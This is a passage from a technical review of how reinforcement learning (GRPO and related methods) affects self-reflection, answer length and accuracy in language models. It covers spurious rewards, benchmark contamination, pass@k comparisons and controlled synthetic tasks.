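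The starting rate is less clear than the phrase "from scratch" suggests. Zeng and colleagues also include Mistral-Small-24B among the models whose verification rose three- to four-fold. If verification rose by that factor to about 50 per cent, it must have started at 12 to 17 per cent, not near zero. Even a start near zero might not show that the base model lacked the habit, because it solved only 11.6 per cent of OlympiadBench and may have had few coherent solutions to verify. One base-model answer that Zeng and colleagues print, to a problem about averages, is a garbled instruction followed by a list of multiples of 3. The share of coherent answers that contain verification would be a better measure of the habit, and it may have started higher.

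The result does show that a model can learn to re-check its work without learning to write "wait". Kou and colleagues counted almost no uses of the word in a zero-RL model trained from the same Mistral base. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, Zeng and colleagues found that the frequency of seven keywords, including "wait", "recheck" and "however", stayed low and nearly flat while the labelled behaviours increased. Many of the labelled answers they read contained verification or backtracking but none of the keywords.

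GPT-4o may also have labelled too generously. The instructions told it to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours and encouraged it to look for others beyond the four, which could have led it to find such behaviours in any orderly solution. Zeng and colleagues themselves count recalculating a dot product before finding an angle as implicit verification, although this could be an ordinary step in the solution. Kou and colleagues found that a language-model judge can badly mislabel a base model's answers, and similar errors here may have made the Qwen models look more reflective at the start of training than they were. For DeepSeek-Math, the keywords probably undercount reflection and the labels probably overcount it. A panel of human readers could narrow the range between the two estimates, especially if they didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

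### When answers grow without more reflection

Answers became longer in nine of the ten runs by Zeng and colleagues, but the extra text wasn't always reasoning. Mistral-7B-v0.1 produced incoherent text in a mixture of languages, and many of its answers ran until they hit the length limit. Average length alone would have made this run look like the successful ones, so Zeng and colleagues also reported the share of answers that the limit cut off and the average length of those that ended normally.

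A loose reward can have a similar effect. When Tang and colleagues used a format reward that did not require a proper ending, the model added garbled text after its result. Answers quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. Requiring each answer to end with a closing tag and a stop signal solved the problem.

Reinforcement learning can lengthen even coherent answers unnecessarily. Tang and colleagues found that a model's answers to easy questions it already got right kept getting longer as training continued, which they call "length inertia". They later took the shortest of several correct answers to each question, had the model remove parts it identified as redundant, and fine-tuned the original trillion-parameter base model on the result. The new model scored 92.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 88.1 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 89.1 and 84.2 per cent for the model that had written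 the longer answers. The gain may come from fine-tuning only on correct answers rather than from brevity, but the removed text was evidently not essential.

### How GRPO can favour longer wrong answers

Liu and colleagues trace some of the growth to a detail of GRPO. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Let answer yᵢ have Lᵢ tokens and advantage Aᵢ, and let ∇ log π(x) stand for the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of the text x most steeply. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the update for a group of G answers is

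(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ)

where yᵢₜ is the t-th token of answer i, given everything before it. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this simplifies to

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

GRPO therefore weights each answer by Aᵢ/Lᵢ. Suppose that eight of sixteen answers are correct, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. A wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a weight of −1/500 = −0.002, and a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets −0.0002. The update penalizes the short answer ten times as heavily, even though both are equally wrong.

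| Answer | Weight in GRPO | Weight in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +0.002 | +0.5 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +0.0002 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.002 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.0002 | −0.5 |

Over many updates, this favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. It could also let useless reflection persist. A wrong answer in which the model writes "let me check" twenty times is likely to be long, so GRPO would do little to discourage the phrase.

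Dr. GRPO, the corrected version that Liu and colleagues propose, removes the division by length and the division by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the answers get right. Without either division, an answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average, apart from a constant factor shared by all answers. With two correct answers out of sixteen, a correct one has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65.

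Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers became longer as the reward improved. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy.

In the same study, a Llama model's accuracy and answer length rose together under GRPO, as R1-Zero's had. Dr. GRPO improved accuracy without the same growth in length. Liu and colleagues warn that the GRPO run could give the false impression that long reasoning had emerged in Llama.

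Liu and colleagues found the same division by answer length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including those of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the bias isn't confined to GRPO. It may be part of the reason answers grew longer in those replications.

It is uncertain whether the bias affected R1-Zero. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of each whole answer and doesn't divide by length, but this formula may be a simplified version of the one DeepSeek used in training. The bias can't be the only cause of growing answers, because Zeng and colleagues removed the division by each answer's length and still saw growth in nine of ten models.

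Tang and colleagues found the opposite with their 104-billion-parameter model, whose answers grew substantially without the division by length and stayed the same length with it. They used the undivided version at first to encourage long reasoning, then switched to the divided one to keep answers from growing further.

Both results could be right, given the weights in the table. Dividing by length reduces the influence of every long answer. If a model's long answers are mostly wrong, this weakens the penalty on them and answers grow. If they are mostly correct, it weakens the reinforcement that would otherwise have made answers longer. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, which may have produced fewer correct long answers. In both studies, changing how the algorithm averaged over tokens altered the growth in answer length, even though the reward for correctness stayed the same.

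## Experiments that change the starting model or the reward

Two training runs usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows why only one of the models began to self-reflect. Several groups have therefore changed only the starting model or only the reward. Some have also built artificial tasks for which they know exactly what the model could do before RL.

### Two models and one game

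In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of three billion parameters the same RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers into a target using the four basic operations. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out similarly poor at the game. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent.

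Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, or working back from the goal ("to reach 75, we need a number divisible by..."), in the models' answers. Before any RL, all four were more common in Qwen's answers than in Llama's, and more common even than in those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which rarely backtracked. During training, verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen's answers as its accuracy rose, while both stayed rare in Llama's.

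Late in the run, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. A count of reflection markers would have fallen, even though the model was still rejecting failed attempts.

Qwen and Llama differ in much more than these four behaviours, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours directly. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then fine-tuned each model on a small set of them before RL, a step they call priming. Each of these sets included backtracking, alone or with other behaviours. After RL, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. They also made two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with the reasoning replaced by the same number of placeholder tokens. Llama primed on these stayed at 30 to 35 per cent accuracy, so longer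 answers alone did not help.

Priming worked equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Those examples showed Llama how to try something, reject it and try something else, though they could not have taught it which solutions were correct. It apparently learned that from the reward for correct answers.

When the priming examples contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. RL had also erased the "Wait," that Kou and colleagues planted in a Qwen model. The tasks may explain why backtracking and verification survived but the planted "Wait," did not. Most Countdown puzzles need several attempts, and the target makes it easy to see that an attempt has failed. The planted "Wait," came from short, correct solutions with nothing to fix.

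Priming on Countdown solutions might teach behaviours that only help in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried general mathematical text. They used a language model to select OpenWebMath documents that contained the four behaviours, and a control set that contained almost none. The same model rewrote both sets as questions followed by thoughts and an answer. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other before RL. Llama became about as good at Countdown as Qwen when trained on the documents with the four behaviours, but the control set helped little.

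These experiments are good evidence that a model's habits before RL affect how much it gains from RL, but weaker evidence for Gandhi and colleagues' claim that the habits are a precondition. Llama had only 250 steps to develop them, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. In the runs by Zeng and colleagues, a larger Llama model verified its work three to four times as often after RL on ordinary mathematics problems as before.

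### Rewards unrelated to correctness

If RL spreads re-checking because re-checking leads to correct answers, a reward that ignores correctness should not spread it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 49.4 per cent of MATH500 before training. They trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps under each of several reward rules. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, except that the run rewarding wrong answers used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

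| Answers that earn the reward | Gain on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those that match the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Those that match a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put anything in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. It also worked, at varying speeds, when the chance of a reward was 0.1, 30 or 70 per cent. When no answer was rewarded, the model did not change, as expected if every advantage is zero.

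Shao and colleagues tracked "code reasoning" rather than self-reflection. Code reasoning is their term for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. It appeared in 65 per cent of the model's MATH500 answers before RL, and in about 90 per cent or more after training with any of the spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without it 28.0 per cent.

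These figures account for the starting score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 is 49.4. If the two success rates had stayed the same while code reasoning rose to 90 per cent, the score would have been 57.6, a gain of 8 points. Even with code in every answer, it would have reached only 60.9. The model trained on random rewards reached 70.8, so something besides the use of code must have improved too.

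The prompt probably explains much of the remainder. Shao and colleagues tested the model with Qwen's official prompt, which lowers its score. Liu and colleagues found that the same base model solves 69.0 per cent of MATH500 when given only the question. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that replacing the prompt with meaningless filler text raised the score by 19.4 per cent. If this means percentage points, the model reaches almost 69 per cent without any further training. Random rewards may mostly have taught the model to answer despite a poorly suited prompt.

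### How a random reward can favour a habit

A random reward is as likely to raise the probability of an answer as to lower it, so on average it should have no effect. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle on a mechanism for the effect it observed. A revision from February 2026 attributes it to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a probability. According to Shao and colleagues, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do.

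The asymmetry follows from the objective. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the answer was sampled, and suppose clipping applies when r is outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. GRPO pushes r up until it reaches 1.2 if the advantage is +1, and down until it reaches 0.8 if the advantage is −1. If both advantages are equally likely, the pushes cancel out within the range. Above 1.2 only the downward push remains, and below 0.8 only the upward one.

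This works in both directions for a token that starts with a probability of 10 per cent. A token that starts at 90 per cent can never reach 1.2 times that probability, which would be 108 per cent, so it can be pulled back up after a fall but not pushed down after a rise. Over many updates, likely tokens should therefore tend to become likelier.

A bias towards likely tokens fits the case of code reasoning, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used in most of its answers. It fits R1-Zero's "wait" much less well, because the word was almost absent early in the run and the bias would not have helped it until something else made it common. The size of the bias is also disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites work that finds it too small to explain the gains, and attributes them to the strength of the starting model instead.

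The type of reward can also determine which way a habit changes. On logic puzzles, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B used code less often after training with correct rewards, while random and format rewards made no significant difference. An informative reward can evidently weaken an established habit. If a reflection marker became equally more common under random and correct rewards, the increase would be little evidence that the marker is useful.

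### Did the model remember the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model completed any question exactly.

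To test Qwen on problems it could not have seen before, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions, such as 45² − (94/6)/((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81², and trained the model to evaluate them. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains on MATH500 come from contamination, not from Qwen's mathematical ability.

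The leak is well documented, but the experiment does not fully support the conclusion. Evaluating a long expression takes accurate calculation, while many MATH500 problems take some planning. A habit such as writing code could help with planning but not calculation, and then random rewards would work on MATH500 and fail on arithmetic even without memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' result on AIME 2025, which postdates all their models, is closer to a fair test. The spurious and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. However, the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

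Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that Wu and colleagues found contamination only in test sets such as MATH500, and that its own training questions do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's known sources. Even if the training questions are clean, a score measured on MATH500 could still be affected by contamination. The paper's abstract also claims that spurious rewards can help beyond contaminated settings. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) still starts from the hypothesis that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

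Most models from other families gained little from spurious rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests, and some got worse. OLMo-2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found a large gain from random rewards in a variant of OLMo-2 with different prior training. The experiment used strings of random tokens as questions and assigned rewards by coin toss. When the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The outcome was very different with the random tokens alone. The instruction must have led the model to write answers in the style of a worked solution, which the random updates could then reinforce.

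RL training raised accuracy by nearly 50 points without any information about which answers were right, so even a very large gain does not show that the reward taught the model to reason.

### Choosing between known strategies

Nobody can list everything an ordinary pretrained model could do before RL. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by inventing a form of arithmetic and teaching it to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The numbers run from 0 to 10, results above 10 wrap round (so 7 + 6 is 2), and the numbers have new names in each problem.

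Both types of problem use arithmetic modulo 11. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations. Starting from 7, for example, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result and asks for the starting number. If adding 3 and then 1 to x gives 3, x must be 10.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach the model to reason forward through the operations, backward from the result, or in either direction at random. Forward reasoning suits evaluation, where the model only has to carry out the steps, and backward reasoning suits inversion, where it can undo them one at a time. The SFT problems had two to five steps. They then ran RL using GRPO with a reward for the correct answer, on either problems of that length or harder ones with six to nine steps.

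| Strategy taught before RL | Accuracy on 6–9 steps before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned to use the suitable one for each type of problem within about 40 steps, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy selection. Models that knew only one strategy never found the other. The backward model reached 96.0 per cent on hard inversion problems but only 11.6 per cent on hard evaluation problems, no better than before RL.

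RL also made a known strategy more reliable, but only when the training problems were harder than those used in SFT, and this improvement was slower than selection. In a related study, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) varied pretraining, mid-training and RL in a controlled setting. According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, Zhang's team found that RL strengthens a model's reasoning and extends it to harder problems when the training problems are slightly harder than those used in pretraining.

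Selection might explain why "wait" spreads. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90 per cent of the RL problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. They suggest that R1's "aha moments" may have become more common in the same way, because the training problems favoured them. But if selection were the only cause, a model should learn to re-check only where it helps. Tang and colleagues' model kept lengthening its answers to easy questions it already got right, so selection of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

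In these experiments, RL never produced a new strategy. If SFT had included chains of two problems, with the answer to one used as an input to the next, RL extended them to chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL did not teach the model to chain problems at all, although the model could solve each one on its own. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, however, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that longer training on hard problems may produce new abilities.

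### Combining separate skills

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a different conclusion about combination. They created biographies of fictional people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. Some questions required facts memorised in training, others required facts given in an accompanying text, and combined questions required both. For example, a combined question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The text names the editor, but the model has to remember who the partner is.

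After SFT on combined questions, one version of the model answered 90.3 per cent of new questions correctly if they followed a familiar chain of relationships, but only 18.4 per cent if the chain included a relationship it had never been questioned about. Another version learned the two skills separately and scored 35.2 and 24.1 per cent on the same tests. RL on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled its scores. The same RL did much less for models that had learned only one of the skills, and almost nothing for models whose similar starting scores came from seeing some combined questions in SFT.

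Cheng and colleagues then gave the models up to 512 attempts at each question. The version taught combined questions matched its RL-trained successor with about 32 attempts, but the version taught separate skills never caught up with its own. The researchers conclude that RL amplified existing behaviour in the first case and synthesised a new skill in the second.

RL also changed the errors made by the model with separate skills. Before RL, 86 per cent of its first mistakes occurred when looking up facts in the text, typically early in the chain. Afterwards, 70 per cent were failures to recall a fact from memory, typically near the end. RL had improved how the model moved between text and memory, but it could not supply facts the model had forgotten.

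"New skill" is still a generous description. The model already answered between 24 and 35 per cent of combined questions correctly before RL, so it must have combined text and memory at least some of the time. The persistent gap at 512 attempts shows that RL enabled the model to solve some questions it could not practically solve before, but not that combining text and memory was new.

The starting rate may also explain why Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no progress on chained problems. A model trained with GRPO learns from a question only if some of its sampled answers succeed and others fail. A group of eight answers contains at least one success about 89 per cent of the time if the success rate is 24 per cent, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it is 0.1 per cent. If so, both groups of researchers could be right about their own models, and RL would combine skills only if the starting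 model occasionally combined them by chance.

### A case where RL built something new

The strongest evidence for creation comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small language model from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew everything it had read. The strings follow replacement rules. Suppose that b can be expanded into dff, c into ae, and a into bc. The model's task is to shrink a string back to a single letter:

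dffae → bae → bc → a

Each arrow shows one rule being applied. The pretraining text consisted of random sequences of these single-rule steps, some expanding a string and others shrinking it.

During RL, Abdulsalam and colleagues rewarded the model only if it ended on the correct letter and followed the required format. They also limited it to 256 tokens, so on harder strings it would run out of tokens if it applied one rule at a time. Solving those strings required a shortcut, such as going from bae straight to a, which they call a macro, or from dffae straight to bc, which applies two independent rules at once.

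With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model solved problems of the hardest kinds within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues knew the rules, so they could check each shortcut (macro) and confirm that the model was using valid ones. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had already used most of its macros at earlier checkpoints, so it was no longer finding them by luck each time.

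This meets the report's definition of creation for complete solutions to the hardest problems, at a budget of 1,024 samples. The model must have occasionally produced individual shortcuts in its attempts, or RL could not have reinforced them. But the shortcuts did not come from the pretraining text, whereas R1-Zero's "wait" almost certainly did.

### What the model needed first

Pretraining still determined whether RL could find the shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the pretraining sequences favoured contractions, the steps that shorten a string. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction would be 1 in 4 with equal weights and 4 in 7 with a fourfold weight on contractions. Models trained on text with few contractions never developed shortcuts reliably. To test whether only the number of contractions mattered, they pretrained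 a model on a control text with as many contractions as one of the successful versions but fewer in a row. This model hardly developed shortcuts either, apparently because it needed to see whole reductions carried through, not just the individual rules.

If something similar holds for self-reflection, pretraining passages in which someone doubts a result, redoes the work and reaches a conclusion would matter much more than isolated uses of "wait". This is speculative, but it would fit Gandhi and colleagues' finding that enriched mathematical text prepared Llama for RL.

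Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which retrains the model on its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then stalled, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. To explain this, they work out what GRPO does to any feature of an answer. If n of the G answers to a question are correct, and the feature appears in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones, the direction of GRPO's push depends on

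k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

The feature could also be the word "wait". Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and "wait" appears in 2 of them and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones. The difference between the two rates is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the word less common. Rejection fine-tuning would also reduce it, from 11 in 16 answers towards the 2 in 4 found among correct answers, but GRPO can push it lower than that. The formula leaves out clipping, answer length and the drift penalty, so it shows only a tendency.

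### The same test in a larger model

A language model trained on letter strings might have memorised useful replacements without learning a general method, so Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on simplifying logical circuits. For example, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A in two steps, because B XOR B is always 0 and A XOR 0 is A. A model taught to simplify one gate at a time would write both steps, while a macro goes directly to A.

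They gave the gates meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model what each one did, using only single-step examples. A 128-token limit again made shortcuts necessary on the harder circuits. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits in four groups of increasing difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. Every one of these solutions used a valid macro.

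The model also applied its macros to variables it had not seen in those positions, and it correctly used a related shortcut, which training had never required, on 7 of 9 circuits. But what it learned through RL extended only to close relatives of the trained cases. It never used the absorption rule, which simplifies (X AND Y) OR X to X, on any of the 11 circuits where the rule would have worked.

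It is harder to show that RL created a new behavior here than with the letter strings. Qwen3-4B's training data included a great deal of mathematics and logic, in which writers often skip steps. Once the model has learned what the gates do, it can still draw on that training despite their meaningless names. RL may have transferred an existing habit of skipping steps to a new notation.

### From small models to R1-Zero

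Excerpts published by Liu and colleagues show that DeepSeek-V3-Base could already stop and restart a solution before RL. In that respect it resembles Qwen in the Countdown experiment, or the model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues had taught both strategies. RL made those models much better without having to add new behaviours. The larger Llama model in Gandhi and colleagues' comparison also showed more of the four behaviours than the small one, although not much more backtracking. If this holds generally, a base model with 671 billion parameters should start with a wider range of behaviours than any of the small models, which favours the view that RL amplifies existing behaviours.

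The length of R1-Zero's training supports the view that RL could have found new strategies. Shortcuts in the letter-string task spread only after thousands of iterations, so runs of 250 to 1,000 steps, like those with Llama and the invented arithmetic, would probably have been too short to show them. The absence of new strategies in a short run on a small model is therefore poor evidence that RL found none in R1-Zero's much longer run.

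In the letter-string and circuit tasks, a tight length limit also made shorter solutions necessary, so RL taught the models to compress several steps into one. R1-Zero, by contrast, had room for tens of thousands of tokens, and its answers grew longer. When a model re-checks its work, it adds steps without knowing whether the answer needs them. Countdown is the only one of these artificial tasks in which longer answers with more attempts clearly helped, and there the habit of backtracking had to come from the base model or from priming.

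Countdown also makes checking unusually easy, because the target is given and the model only has to compare its result with it. When R1-Zero solves √(a − √(a + x)) = x, there is no such sign that a step has gone wrong. It could make a similar comparison by substituting its answer into the original equation, but it would have to do so unprompted. If it drops a minus sign in the middle of a derivation, it has to find the error in a line that looks like all the others. The arithmetic, biography, letter-string and circuit tasks do not isolate the ability to notice such mistakes, because their rewards can rise simply because a model chooses a better method or combines steps correctly.

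## How much of the trained model's reasoning the base model can show

Researchers can also judge what RL adds by comparing a trained model with its base model on ordinary mathematics problems. If the base model matches the trained one when given more attempts, a different first word or a little outside help, RL did not have to create the ability to solve them. But most of these comparisons measure only how many problems a model solves, and a base model may occasionally solve a problem without consistently re-checking its work.

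### More attempts

The most disputed comparison comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues. Their RL-trained models solved far more problems than the base models on the first attempt, but the lead often disappeared when each model had many attempts. They took this as evidence that current RL mainly helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions that the base model can already produce.

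The comparison rests on pass@k, or success within k attempts. If a researcher has sampled n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 16, a choice of four misses both in 1,001 of 1,820 cases, so pass@4 is 0.45.

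The pass@k curves of a base model and its RL-trained version can cross when RL makes the model more reliable on some problems but less varied overall. Suppose the base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while the trained model has a 40 per cent chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 20 per cent of the set on average and the base model solves 5 per cent. The base model overtakes it at the fourteenth attempt, and after 64 attempts it has solved about 96 per cent of the problems, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

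In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a milder case of this. They trained two Qwen3 base models with zero-RL and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@64 (%) | pass@128 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
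| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

The trained models also gave less varied answers. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the 4B base model averaged 15.6 different openings, while its trained version averaged 3.2.

Pass@k measures only whether answers are right, not how the model reached them. With 256 attempts, the two 4B models solve the same share of problems, but the base model writes "Wait" 0.3 times per answer and the trained model about 5.7 times. The base model can make up for whatever the trained model gains from extra reflection on the first attempt by trying often enough, but that does not mean the base model reflects.

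Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that RL had apparently taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to solve. At temperature 0, the model got them wrong before RL and right afterwards. When its answers were sampled at random, the base model solved them 23.5 per cent of the time in a single attempt, 91 per cent of them within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is a clear but easy case of amplification, because the base model could already solve these problems about one time in four.

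### Lucky answers and longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a correct answer among hundreds of samples may be luck, as Qu also warns. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. A model's wrong answers are not random, and it may repeat one mistake many times, but a model whose answers vary more makes more distinct guesses. In 16 attempts at a problem, the 4B base model gave 9.4 different answers on average and the trained model 8.0. The base model's score also rose by 18 points between 64 and 256 attempts, where luck matters most, while the trained model's rose by less than 10. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so luck may have helped the two models' curves to cross. Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful answers and reporting how many reached the right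 result by faulty reasoning, a check Yue and colleagues also used.

Other replies concern the training. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL can expand what a model can solve, so curves that cross after a short run need not cross after a long one. Du and colleagues also saw some benefit from longer training. When they restarted a run that seemed to have plateaued and continued it for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. The model had learned more, but the base model might still have been able to produce the new solutions.

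The training a model gets before RL may matter as much as the length of the RL run. Qu, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that RL applied directly to pretraining checkpoints could raise scores even at large k, whereas fine-tuning followed by RL mostly sharpened what the model already did. R1-Zero was trained the first way, so results from models fine-tuned before RL may understate what R1-Zero's training could add. On the controlled tasks with composed skills and letter strings, hundreds of attempts by the starting model also failed to close the gap with the trained model.

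However, a pass@k curve is the wrong measure of whether RL taught the model to re-check its work. RL might expand the set of solvable problems by improving the model's algebra, or it might teach a habit of re-checking that the base model lacked without expanding that set. To measure re-checking, one has to look at the text of the answers.

### Sharper sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried to match the trained model's accuracy with a base model, without any training. Their method, power sampling, draws whole answers in proportion to a power of the probability that the base model gives them. With the fourth power, an answer twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be drawn. The sampler approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft. Karan and Du reported results on MATH500 close to those of GRPO.

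Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce an effect this large. With the same settings and a limit of 8,192 tokens, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH500 from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while RL raised it to 84.4. Across three base models, power sampling recovered 18 to 27 per cent of RL's gain. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of answers that broke off without a result rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

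Sharpening also seems unlikely to bring out self-reflection. A detour that begins with an improbable "wait" lowers the probability of the whole answer. If the detour makes the answer 100 times less probable than the direct one, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it 100 million times less probable. RL with a correctness reward can favour the detour if it leads to the right result. Zhang and colleagues did not count reflection in the power-sampled answers, so this remains a prediction.

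### The effect of an opening word

A much simpler intervention came closer to the trained model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. They tested 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampling 16 answers to each of 30 training problems with each opening. Without using the correct answers, they picked the opening that led to the most agreement among the sampled answers. The search chose a paragraph break followed by "Okay" for OLMo-3-7B and "Alright," for Qwen3-14B.

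| Base model and test | No fixed opening (%) | Fixed opening (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |

On MATH500, the opening recovers all or nearly all of the gain from RL. On the harder AIME problems, it recovers about half of OLMo-3's gain on the 2024 set and three fifths on the 2025 set. It recovers almost all of Qwen3-14B's gain on AIME, but the trained Qwen model is a weaker baseline. Wang and colleagues trained it for 300 steps, whereas the OLMo-3 model is the Allen Institute's release from a much longer run.

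Wang and colleagues also searched the MATH500 answers for phrases that suggest checking ("let me verify", "plug it back"), backtracking ("wait", "hold on", "that's not right") or trying another approach ("alternatively"). The table gives the share of answers with at least one such phrase.

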